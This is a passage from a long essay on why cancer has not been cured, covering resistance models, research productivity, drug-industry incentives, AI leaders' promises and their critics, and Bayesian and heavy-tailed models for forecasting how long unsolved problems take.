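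People with advanced cancer usually have more than one tumour, so Bozic and colleagues applied the model to 22 patients with pancreatic, bowel or skin cancer, who had between 1 and 30 visible metastases. The model predicted that treatment with one drug would fail in all 22. Two drugs had a better than 95% chance of curing the eight patients with the least cancer, but up to a 28% chance of failing in the worst cases, provided that no single mutation made cells resistant to both drugs. If one such mutation was possible, the model predicted no cures.

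These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. If cells divide daily instead of weekly, even two fully independent drugs would fail in 37% of the patients. The model also leaves out treatments that use the immune system, whose cells can also multiply and adapt. But it helps explain the uneven record. Combinations of several drugs cured childhood leukaemia and Hodgkin's disease. Chronic myeloid leukaemia may be an exception because only perhaps 0.1% of its cells can regrow the disease, which leaves far fewer chances for resistance. *Fitness Conferred by BCR-ABL Kinase Domain Mutations*, another modelling study, likewise concludes that most of these patients have at most one type of resistance mutation at diagnosis.

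The arithmetic also explains why people have so often thought a cure was close. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, writing for Project Syndicate, recalls that Farber's first leukaemia drugs produced unprecedented but temporary remissions in the 1940s. In the 1990s James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that the researcher Judah Folkman would cure cancer in two years by cutting off the blood supply to tumours. Two years later Watson admitted he had been wrong and extended his prediction by another two years. The best-known drug from that work modestly extends some patients' lives. Agar concludes that people who can see how a solution might work tend to expect it too soon.

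He is right about the tendency, but the gap between a near-cure and a cure can also hide progress. Researchers could spend decades developing single drugs that cure nobody, and then cure most patients by combining two of them. Somebody counting cures would see no progress during those decades. This hasn't happened for most common cancers, because drugs with no shared weakness are hard to find. Some cancer cells, for example, have pumps that expel many unrelated drugs. So the biology is hard, but the number of cures so far is a poor measure of how much work remains.

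### Was there too little effort?

If a lack of effort had caused the delay, more research should have brought more progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this by calculating how many years of life falling mortality saved per unit of research.

They calculated the years of life saved from three numbers: the share of deaths a disease causes, the years of life an average victim loses, and the percentage fall in mortality. If cancer causes a quarter of all deaths and shortens the average victim's life by 12 years, a 2% fall in its mortality in one year saves 0.25 × 12 × 0.02 = 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. They measured research by counting the scientific publications about each disease, and separately counted those that reported clinical trials. The cancer figures cover 1975 to 2006, and the heart disease figures 1968 to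 2011.

| Disease | Growth in publications | Fall in years saved per publication | Growth in trials | Fall in years saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

The numbers for all cancers can support opposite conclusions. Publications grew 3.5-fold while years of life saved per publication fell only 1.2-fold, so the annual gain in years of life almost tripled. By that measure, the benefit grew nearly in proportion to the research effort. But most of the gain came early. The annual gain peaked at more than 100 years of life per 1,000 people around 1990, then fell to about 60 in the 2000s while research kept growing. For each published trial, more than 8 years of life were saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s,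 but just over one year by 2006.

Bloom and colleagues calculated cancer mortality from five-year survival, which earlier diagnosis can inflate. Screening for breast and prostate cancer was spreading in the years when their measure peaked, so part of the peak may not be real. The data also stop in 2006, before newer drugs sped up the fall in lung cancer deaths, and research from the 1990s and 2000s helped produce those drugs.

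Guzey, Rischel and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, arguing that the result depends on what counts as one idea. For computer chips, Bloom's team assumed that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, and found that researchers had become 18 times less productive. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers became about 64,000 times more productive. In medicine, Bloom's team counted years of life, because life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line. Guzey and colleagues think each extra year should take more ideas than the last, since the risk of death climbs steeply with age. Under one version of that assumption, medical research became 1.2 times more productive between 1975 and 2006.

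The figures for heart disease support their criticism. Deaths from heart disease fell much faster than deaths from cancer for most of that period, yet measured productivity fell further for heart disease. A field can do very well and still look worse on this measure because it publishes more. The figures therefore can't show that ideas about cancer became harder to find. But they make it unlikely that a shortage of research explains the slow progress after 1990, since research was growing quickly while the yearly gains shrank.

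The decline is steeper for drug approvals. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. That is a roughly hundredfold drop over sixty years. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) with "Moore" spelled backwards.

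In a later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell writes that the decline stopped around 2010 and that yearly approvals, once 20 to 30, have since roughly doubled. But each of the newer drugs treats fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. He also gives reasons to distrust any such count, including that an approval today is not the same as one in the 1960s and that a few drugs matter far more than all the others.

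### Aims and incentives

Scannell attributes much of the rising cost of developing drugs to the success of older ones, and doesn't think that scientists are running out of ideas. Once a good drug loses its patent, its price falls by about 90%, and a new drug for the same disease has to beat something cheap and effective. Companies therefore move from diseases that existing drugs treat well to those that have resisted treatment, such as advanced cancers. If so, the average cost of developing a drug can rise without any single disease becoming harder to treat.

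He attributes the trouble with cancer itself to the poor tests researchers use to choose drugs. They try candidates on cells in a dish or on mice, which often respond differently from patients. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates would work in people, and a weak laboratory test passes 8 of those 10 but also 198 of the 990 that wouldn't work. Only about one in 26 of the drugs entering trials would then work. Screening ten times as many candidates would produce ten times as many good drugs and ten times as many failures, so that share would stay the same. A better test that passed 8 good drugs and only 20 bad ones would raise it to two in seven.

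Over the decades, companies became much faster at screening compounds, but their tests of whether a cancer drug would work remained poor. By 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, chosen with models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Scannell blames incentives. A company can patent a molecule, but it can't easily stop competitors from learning from a better test. So the industry invests too much in new molecules and too little in ways of judging them. It has been partly pursuing the wrong aim and partly held back by incentives, which lie outside the science.

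Patents can stop a drug's development whether or not the drug works. In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats an example from an essay by Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risks. The cancer drug tanespimycin was difficult to make and its patent was about to expire, so further investment was hard to justify.

The long preference for treatment over prevention is the clearest case of a wrong aim. Tobacco control accounted for most of the averted deaths that Goddard's team counted, and it didn't require understanding how tumours evolve. More money for tobacco control in the 1970s would probably have saved more lives by 2000 than the same money spent on drugs, though it would not have brought a cure closer.

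### What AI companies promise

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years (recounted in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, 2026). He expected this to eliminate most cancers, with deaths and new cases both falling by 95% or more. But he was very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time and many can't start until others have finished.

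Since 1991, the American cancer death rate has fallen by about 1.3% a year. At that pace it would fall by about 48% in fifty years and about 73% in a hundred, so compressing a century of progress into a decade would still leave us well short of a 95% reduction. Amodei must also believe that the next century would have brought much faster progress than the last few decades even without AI. That is possible, since cures can come suddenly, but it is a separate assumption and the record doesn't support it.

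In 2026 he made some more cautious statements and some bolder ones. In July he said that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year (IBTimes UK, *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*). In August he conceded that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). That month he also wrote that curing most human disease would be possible in about 5 to 10 years (CBS News, *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*).

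He made his boldest claim in November, in a video for prospective Anthropic investors. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). In a letter to the same investors, the founders said only that AI would "potentially" cure such diseases.

Other AI leaders make similar claims. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI could cut drug discovery from a decade to weeks and perhaps end all disease within ten years, according to NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*. Sam Altman of OpenAI was vaguer, writing in September 2025 that with ten gigawatts of computing power, "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer.

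### What the critics answer

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called Amodei's timeline impossible. Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, said it would be amazing but wasn't likely, according to Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. Javorsky argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that complex biology, poor data and bad incentives hold up cures more than a lack of intelligence does. Marcus mostly agrees with her, but thinks she understates how much AI itself must improve. He expects AI to help most in the near term by giving researchers better tools and by easing work such as paperwork and finding patients for trials.

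The argument about data starts with AlphaFold, AI's greatest success in biology. This Google DeepMind system predicts the shapes of proteins, which used to take researchers years to work out. It learned from a large, clean public collection of known protein shapes, and scientists could check its answers. The website Transformer points out that no such collection exists for cancer. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cell evolve. Martin Borch Jensen, the founder of a biotechnology company, told the site that AI will get stuck on questions that need data nobody can collect at scale.

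This is a good argument against the idea that AI could find a cure just by thinking, but a weaker one against the idea that AI could speed up research by helping to run laboratories and choose experiments. Anthropic has opened its own biology laboratory, and the Allen Institute, a research centre, uses AI agents to analyse and annotate its data. But robots still struggle with delicate bench work. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that studies ageing, says the human hand remains too complex to reproduce. Transformer expects it to take years, if not decades, to build machines that can handle mouse pups.

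Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term because it had advanced most in chemistry, which was rarely the bottleneck in drug development. He wrote before today's models existed, so his judgement of AI's abilities is out of date, but he may still be right about the bottleneck. In the example above, an AI that only proposes more molecules would leave the odds of a successful trial at one in 26. Predicting which molecules will work in people could raise those odds a great deal, but an AI would need better patient data than anyone now has to do so.

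Trials are the other limit. Ricks calls "randomized human proof" the longest part of the process, and clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. Suppose a drug takes four years to find and 7.5 to test. If AI made the search instant, the whole process would take 7.5 years instead of 11.5, making it about one and a half times as fast. For a drug to finish trials of average length by November 2036, when Amodei's decade ends, it would have to enter them by the middle of 2029. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, adds that a better drug doesn't by itself shorten the wait to learn whether patients are alive after five years.

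This is the critics' best argument, but trials can run side by side, so slow ones delay the first cures without limiting how many arrive together. Very effective drugs are also quicker to prove, because a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. Imatinib, for example, went from its first human trial to approval in about three years. Amodei expects many drugs that work this well, and he wants regulators to be ready for them. Researchers could also save time by measuring an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, instead of waiting for deaths, but they first need trials at the old speed to show that the sign predicts survival.

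### The evidence from trials so far

According to Transformer, no drug that its makers described as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026. This is weak evidence against AI speeding up drug development, although critics often cite it. A drug that AI designed in 2021 would normally still be in trials, so critics and optimists should both have expected no approvals by now.

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, says that Vertex tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug on its own. By a common rule of thumb, the industry screens 5,000 to 10,000 compounds for every drug it gets approved, so zero successes from 10,000 is not far below normal. But the result is evidence against the claim that those companies' tools were already many times better than the usual methods.

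Early trials have produced some encouraging results. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug against a lung-scarring disease. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, which the company reported in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of about 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial was small and tested a drug for a different disease, so it provides little evidence about cancer.

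Personalised cancer vaccines train the immune system to attack mutations found in a patient's own tumour. Moderna and Merck tested one in 157 people with melanoma, and those who got it with an immunotherapy drug had a 44% lower risk of recurrence or death than those who got the drug alone. AI's share of the credit is less clear. Many people in Silicon Valley presented a Moderna cancer vaccine as an AI discovery when it made headlines in August 2026. Transformer calls that a huge stretch, because the developers had used only ordinary machine learning and human trials had started before ChatGPT came out.

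Most people in this dispute have something to gain from it. Amodei made his boldest claim while selling shares. Ricks and Leiden lead companies that AI might disrupt, but that would also profit from better drugs. Javorsky's institute wants to slow the race to build superintelligence. The hope of curing cancer is one of the main arguments for that race, as the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* explains when introducing an interview with her.

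Both sides could also be wrong, because their predictions are far apart. To cut cancer deaths by 95% in ten years, the death rate would have to fall by about 26% every year. If it fell by 5% a year instead, about four times the recent pace, it would be 40% lower after ten years. Amodei would then have been badly wrong about cancer becoming a relic, and people who expect AI to make only a modest difference would also have been wrong.

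## What does a run of failures say about how hard a problem is?

A failure is evidence that a problem is hard only to the extent that the failure would have been less likely if the problem were easy. Researchers have looked for a general cure for cancer in the 55 years since the National Cancer Act and haven't found one. People who doubt that a cure is near tend to count every one of those years in their favour, but only some of those years should count for much.

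Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with a red button whose behavior depends on a hidden coin toss. Each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound if the coin landed heads, and a 1% chance if it landed tails. You press once and hear nothing. Silence is about five times as likely after tails (99%) as after heads (20%), so the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance that the next press makes a sound falls from 40.5% to about 14%.

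Now suppose heads gives only a 2% chance of a sound. Silence is then 98% likely after heads and 99% likely after tails, so one silent press lowers the probability of heads from 50% to 49.7%. A hundred silent presses lower it to 27%.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of one hypothesis over another after seeing evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before seeing it (the prior odds) multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Almost nobody had expected a cure for cancer as early as 1972, so people learned very little from the lack of one that year.

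### When waiting teaches nothing

A problem's hazard rate is the chance that somebody solves it in the next unit of time or effort, if nobody has solved it yet. If we know this rate and it never changes, we learn nothing about the problem's difficulty from waiting. A player who knows her die is fair and has failed to roll a six twenty times in a row still has a one in six chance on the next roll. Similarly, if we knew that a general cure had a 2% chance of arriving each year, going 55 years without one would be fairly unlucky (the chance is 33%), but the expected wait from now would still be 50 years, as it was in 1971.

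A long wait can be informative because nobody knows the hazard rate of a research problem. Suppose 100 unsolved problems look alike, but half are easy, with a 10% chance of a solution each year, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. For a problem picked at random, the chance of a solution in the first year is 5.5%. After twenty years, about 6 of the easy problems and 41 of the hard ones remain, and the chance for a remaining problem picked at random is down to 2.2%. Researchers have solved most of the easy problems by then, so a problem that is still open is probably one of the hard ones, even though no problem has become harder.

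A forecaster who sticks to a fixed yearly chance of success can't learn from a run of failures that a problem is harder than expected. Davidson thinks it could be reasonable to start by giving an ambitious technology a 1 in 300 chance of being developed each year, but not to keep that estimate after 10,000 years of failed attempts.

### Laplace's rule and a better version

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Each day is a trial, meaning one attempt at whatever we are forecasting, and Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, he treated all values of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. These assumptions lead to his rule of succession, which gives the chance of success on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after n trials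 with s successes.

For a problem that nobody has solved, s is zero and the rule gives 1/(n + 2). Dividing successes by trials would instead give zero. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer by the AI research group Epoch AI, points out that an estimate of zero would imply nothing could ever be invented for the first time. With one trial a year since 1971, Laplace's rule puts the chance of a general cure next year at 1 in 57.

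The rule's flaw is clear before any trials, when it gives a 50% chance of success on the first one. Somebody who used it in 1971, counting each year as a trial, would have put the chance of a cure at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years, even though it is common knowledge that ambitious research rarely succeeds at once. The forecast also depends on the length chosen for a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 99% with one trial a month and 83% with one trial every two years.

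Both faults matter less as failures accumulate, because the record comes to outweigh the strange starting point. After 55 years without a cure, counting each year as one trial gives a 15.2% chance of a cure in the next ten years, and counting each month as one trial gives 15.4%.

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose where to start. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that she would have given the first trial before anybody began work. A further number, v, sets how firmly she holds that guess. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

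1/(N + n/v).

Under this formula, the forecaster behaves as if she had already watched vN imaginary trials and seen v of them succeed, so Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes. After n real failures, her share of successes across all the trials, imaginary and real, is v/(vN + n), which is the same formula once we divide the top and bottom by v. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Her uncertainty about the hazard rate follows a beta distribution with parameters v and v(N − 1), and each failure adds one to the second parameter.

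When v is 1, the chance of n failures in a row is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n), because almost every term cancels when we multiply the yearly chances of failure. This chance is one half when n is N − 1, so the forecaster's median wait is N − 1 trials.

### An optimist and a sceptic in 1971

Two imaginary observers of the signing ceremony, an optimist and a sceptic, both have v = 1. The optimist's median wait for a general cure is 5 years, roughly what the 1969 advertisement suggested, so his N is 6. The sceptic's median wait is 100 years, so her N is 101.

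| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure in the first year | 1 in 6 | 1 in 101 |
| Chance of a cure in the first ten years | 67% | 9% |
| Chance, as seen in 1971, of 55 years without a cure | 8% | 65% |
| Chance of a cure next year, after 55 failures | 1 in 61 | 1 in 156 |
| Chance of a cure in the next ten years | 14% | 6% |
| Median wait from now | 60 years | 155 years |

The optimist has had to cut his estimate of the yearly chance of success tenfold, while the sceptic has cut hers by about a third, so they now disagree much less. His estimate was 17 times hers in 1971 and is now about two and a half times hers.

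The record also favours the sceptic over the optimist by about 8 to 1, because she gave a run of 55 failures a 65% chance and he gave it 8%. An onlooker who trusted them equally in 1971 should now be 89% confident that the sceptic is right, and should put the chance of a cure in the next ten years at about 7%. But someone who had favoured the optimist by nine to one would still lean slightly towards him.

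Half a century without a cure is strong evidence against a forecast of a cure in five years, but it does little to distinguish between sceptical forecasts. A pessimist with a median of 1,000 years would have given the 55 failures a 95% chance, compared with the sceptic's 65%, a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1. Davidson argues similarly that past failure in AI mostly undermines confident forecasts of early success, and that anyone who thinks success in the near future is very unlikely must rely mainly on an initial belief that the problem is very hard.

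These results depend on v. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and he uses examples to support this. Suppose the first estimate of the chance of success is 1 in 100 a year. With v = 0.1, fifty years of failure cut it to 1 in 600, which seems an overreaction, since a run of that length was never very surprising. With v = 10, even a hundred years of failure cut it only to 1 in 110, which seems too small a change.

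A forecaster who stubbornly keeps to his guess through a run of failures gives other people more reason to stop listening to him. If the optimist had held his guess with v = 10, he would still put the chance of success next year at about 1 in 11. But he would have given the actual record less than one chance in a thousand, and the evidence would favour the sceptic over him by about 700 to 1.

The estimate also depends on when the count begins. Farber's first leukaemia remissions came in the late 1940s, and a count from 1947 gives 79 failures. The optimist's chance for next year then becomes 1 in 85 and the sceptic's 1 in 180. Counting from antiquity, when doctors already knew of cancer, would make any cure look hopeless, but a year of ancient medicine is not comparable to a year of modern research. Davidson faced the same difficulty with AI, because people have always tried to automate their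 work. He weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. By these measures, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count for only 139 to 220 modern years.

### One cure or many?

The calculation treats a cure as all-or-nothing, so it counts the year doctors learned to cure testicular cancer as a failure, the same as a year in which nothing happened. That is formally correct for the question "when will there be a general cure?", but it leaves out most of what people have learned since 1971.

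Suppose researchers work on 20 diseases and cure one every ten years for 50 years. If only a cure for all 20 counts as success, they have failed 50 years in a row. If we count each disease separately, they have had five successes in 900 disease-years of trying, or one in every 180. With 15 diseases left and the same chance for each, the next cure should come in about 12 years. But curing all 15 should take about 600 years, because some will take much longer than average.

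The 600-year figure depends on the diseases being independent. If many of them share a weakness, a single discovery could cure several at once. The same assumption can make a forecast far too pessimistic when a project has several necessary parts. The optimist gives a general cure a 1 in 7 chance over the next ten years. If it needs two independent breakthroughs, each with that chance, the chance of a cure falls to 2%, and with three it falls to 0.3%. Davidson shows how strong the assumption is with a project of 1,000 parts. In a model with independent parts, finishing 997 of them would not change the forecast for any of the other three.

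Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that a field made up of many different problems tends to follow a law of logarithmic returns. People first solve the problems that need the fewest resources, so each doubling of total resources produces roughly the same gain. If resources grow exponentially, the gains arrive at a steady pace. One of his examples is the pattern behind Eroom's law, in which drug approvals stay steady while spending rises exponentially. He also calculates that if medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months every decade, each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life.

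On this view, slow and steady gains against cancer are normal for a large field rather than a string of failures, but the pace holds only while resources keep growing. The law is an approximation for mature fields. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher near the start of a field and lower near its end.

### When nobody knows even the order of magnitude

The optimist and the sceptic both had a definite first guess, but for some problems nobody can say whether a solution will take a thousand researcher-years or a million. Cotton-Barratt argues that the chance of solving such a problem often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is about as likely to bring success as doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000.

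If every doubling between some lowest and some highest plausible difficulty is equally likely to contain the solution, difficulty has a log-uniform distribution. Let z be the effort that people have spent without success, and y the greatest effort the problem could need. The chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds is

ln 2 / ln(y/z).

If the difficulty could be up to 100 times the effort so far, this chance is ln 2/ln 100, or about 15%. The forecast is not very sensitive to the upper limit. The chance is 30% with a limit of 10 times the effort so far, and 5% with a limit of a million times.

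A Pareto distribution doesn't need the upper limit. The chance that a problem needs more than c times the effort so far is c^(−α), where the shape parameter α sets how quickly that chance falls as c grows. The next doubling of effort has a 50% chance of success if α is 1, and a 29% chance if α is 0.5. Because the distribution is scale-free, this chance is the same for every doubling, however much effort has already failed.

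In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) proposed this model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. They based it partly on Laplace's rule with an unknown hazard rate and partly on dimensional analysis. The dimensional argument is that a forecaster with no sense of a problem's scale should reach the same answer whether she measures in months or decades.

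So claiming to know nothing about a problem's difficulty is not enough to settle a forecast. Two people who both claim this can give very different chances of solving the problem in the next doubling of effort, depending on what they assume about the upper end of the range of difficulty. The log-uniform model with a limit of 100 gives a 15% chance and puts the median difficulty at ten times the effort so far, whereas the Pareto model with a shape of 1 gives 50% and puts the median at twice the effort so far.

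The choice of distribution also affects planning. Suppose two forecasters both expect a median wait of 55 years. One uses a Pareto distribution over years with a shape of 1, which gives a 15% chance that the wait ends within ten years. The other uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 years, which gives about 0.1%. *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Fallenstein and Mennen's work, quotes their conclusion that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median.

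All scale-free models are weak in the near term because they allow success at any moment, even tomorrow, and we can often see that success tomorrow is out of the question. Fallenstein and Mennen dealt with this by instead forecasting when it will become clear how much more progress AGI requires. MIRI quotes their comparison to predicting when an aeroplane will start taxiing to the runway, rather than when it will take off.

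The same correction matters for cancer. If we are confident that no treatment now in clinical trials is a general cure, we can rule one out for roughly the next eight years, given how long trials usually take, and we should count those years as failures already. The optimist's chance of a cure in the next ten years then drops from 14% to 3%, even though his view of how hard the problem is hasn't changed.

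### The Lindy effect and Gott's argument

People often take a shortcut to a similar forecast by assuming that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The Lindy effect is the claim that the expected remaining life of things that don't wear out, such as books or ideas, grows with their age. Lifetimes that follow a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter above 1 have this property. If the shape parameter is 2, the average remaining life equals the current age.

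The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued for a rule of this kind in 1993. If you come across something at a random moment of its existence, there is a 50% chance that you are in the middle half of its life, in which case its future will be between one third and three times as long as its past. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. By his rule, it had a 50% chance of lasting between about 3 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

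Gott's rule, applied to the 55 years without a general cure, gives a median further wait of 55 years, with a 50% confidence interval of 18 to 165 years. This median matches the Pareto model with a shape of 1 and is close to the optimist's current median of 60 years. The optimist expected such a short wait in 1971 that the 55 failures now account for nearly all of his estimate.

The shortcut is safe when the wait has already lasted much longer than anyone had good reason to expect. Davidson gives an example where it fails: a new building that has stood for about a month. It would be silly to guess that it will stand for about another month, since most buildings last far longer. The sceptic is in the same position with cancer. She always expected the wait to last about a century, so she has no reason to replace her median of 155 years with 55.

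Gott's argument also works only if the moment of observation is random. A guest at a wedding reception who applied it to the marriage would predict a divorce within days. The moments when people ask how long a problem will stay unsolved aren't random either, because they tend to ask at anniversaries or just after someone has announced a breakthrough.

### Why growing effort shortens the wait

To turn a forecast in units of effort into a date, we also need to estimate how much effort people will put in each year. If a field has worked at a constant rate for 55 years, doubling its total effort takes another 55 years. If the field has been growing, much of the total is recent and the next doubling comes sooner. At 5% growth a year, half of all the effort since 1971 would have fallen in the last 13 years.

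The table assumes that growth has been steady for 55 years and continues. The second-to-last column gives the chance of success in the next ten years if the difficulty is log-uniform up to 100 times the effort so far. The last column gives that chance if the difficulty follows a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1.

| Growth in yearly effort | Time to double total effort | Log-uniform | Pareto |
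|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 years | 4% | 15% |
| 2% | 26 years | 6% | 25% |
| 5% | 14 years | 11% | 40% |
| 10% | 7 years | 21% | 62% |

How fast effort grew matters about as much here as the choice of distribution, so a claim of "fifty years of failure" is incomplete without an account of how the effort was spread over those years.

Davidson builds growth into his formula by counting each 1% increase in total research, instead of each year, as one trial. He derives this from a common economic model of research, dA/dt = δLA^φ, where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. If φ is below 1, as the evidence on research productivity suggests, A grows in proportion to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total research so far. Each 1% increase in research then raises technology by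 a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% if φ = 0.5. So if equal percentage increases in technology all have the same unknown chance of bringing success, equal percentage increases in research do too.

Faster growth means more trials a year, but if it began long ago, it also means that more trials have already failed. A recent acceleration therefore raises the chance of success more than one that has gone on for decades without result. Suppose ordinary growth amounts to one trial a year, and the sceptic puts the chance of success in the next ten years at 6%. If research had instead produced two trials a year since 1971, and continued to, her estimate would be 9% rather than 12%, double the original, because she would have 110 failures to account for. If the pace doubled only from today, her estimate would be 11%, because she would have only 55 failures to account for.

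By the same arithmetic, if AI multiplied useful cancer research tenfold tomorrow, a field that had grown by 5% a year would double its cumulative effort in less than two years. This assumes that the added research can substitute for the earlier kind. Davidson acknowledges that his measure ignores the benefit of spreading research out over time, which matters for slow clinical trials.

### When failure brings success closer

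In all the models with an unknown, constant hazard rate, each failure lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds. In other situations, a failure can raise that chance. Ruma Falk, Abigail Lipson and Clifford Konold described one in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function in a Fruitless Search* (1994). You are looking for a letter that is in your desk with probability 0.8, and you open the desk's eight drawers one at a time. The letter is equally likely to be in any of them, so each drawer starts with a probability of 1/10.

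| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

After four empty drawers, the remaining four, which originally had a probability of 1/10 each, account for 0.4 together, against 0.2 for the letter being somewhere else. The chance that it is in the desk is therefore 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. You are right to be less confident of finding the letter in the desk but more hopeful about the next drawer.

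Both things can happen because there are only eight drawers and an empty one stays empty. Each failure leaves one fewer place where the letter could be, whereas a failed roll of an unknown die rules out nothing for the next roll and is only evidence about the die. Researchers who test a short list of candidate causes, and can rule each one out for good, are doing something like searching the desk. Trying one compound after another from a practically endless supply is more like rolling the die.

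The log-uniform model lies between the two because it has an upper limit. If the limit is 100 times the effort so far, the next doubling of effort has a 15% chance of solving the problem. If that brings no solution, the following doubling has an 18% chance, then 22%, then 27%, since the remaining range keeps shrinking. But each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, so the chance per researcher-year falls at first and begins to rise only when the effort passes about 37% of the maximum. This is reassuring only if there are good grounds for the upper limit, and nobody has shown that a general cure for cancer must arrive by the time research reaches some particular total.

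The letter may not be in the desk, and a general cure may not exist, as Schmidt warned in 1973. Suppose that in 1971 the optimist and the sceptic had each given a 20% chance that a general cure was impossible, and had kept their original medians for the case where it was possible. If a cure is impossible, the 55 failures were certain. If it is possible, the optimist gave them an 8% chance. After those failures, the optimist should think there is a 75% chance that a general cure is impossible, while the sceptic should think the chance is only 28%.

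The optimist now puts the chance of success next year at about 1 in 240, and the sceptic puts it at about 1 in 220, so the optimist has become slightly more pessimistic than the sceptic. Davidson found the same reversal for AI and took it as a reason to distrust very high first-trial probabilities. A long run of failures should push you towards thinking a problem is impossible if you were sure it was either easy or impossible, but much less so if you always thought it might just be hard.

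### What partial progress adds

When we can measure a project's progress, that measure is a better basis for forecasting than a count of failures. For decades, engineers could forecast when a chip would hold a given number of transistors by extending Moore's law, without counting the years in which nobody had reached that number. This method works if we are measuring the thing we care about and know what value we need to reach. The cancer death rate meets neither condition for a general cure, since people quitting smoking can lower it by a third.

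Most hard problems offer only milestones, such as a newly discovered cause or a drug that works for a while. A model with several steps in sequence improves on a simple count in one way, by giving almost no chance of complete success in the first years, when nobody could have finished all the steps. Davidson compared a ten-step model with his basic one, setting both to give the same chance of success within a century. After about fifty years, their yearly chances differed by no more than a factor of two. The step model's only input was that the work was unfinished, so it left open the possibility that just one step remained.

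The steps people have already completed are extra evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on the order in which they tackled them. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the first four took ten years each. If the problem is fairly easy, the fifth also takes ten years. If it is hard, one of the five takes 200 years. When the order of the steps is random, the long step in a hard problem has only a one in five chance of coming last. Four quick steps are therefore five times as likely if the problem is easy as if it is hard, so they are good evidence that the solution is near.

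But researchers rarely work in random order. If they always take the easiest step first, four quick steps are certain under both hypotheses, so they are no evidence about the fifth. The project has finished four of its five steps, but under the hard hypothesis it has used only 40 of the 240 years it needs.

For many tumours, the missing step may be finding a second drug to use with the first, so that no single mutation makes the tumour resistant to both. That step could be harder than all the earlier ones. Doctors have also tended to cure the easier cancers first, so those cures are little evidence of whether pancreatic cancer is ten years from a cure or two hundred.

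## How long do hard problems usually take, and which ones count as similar?

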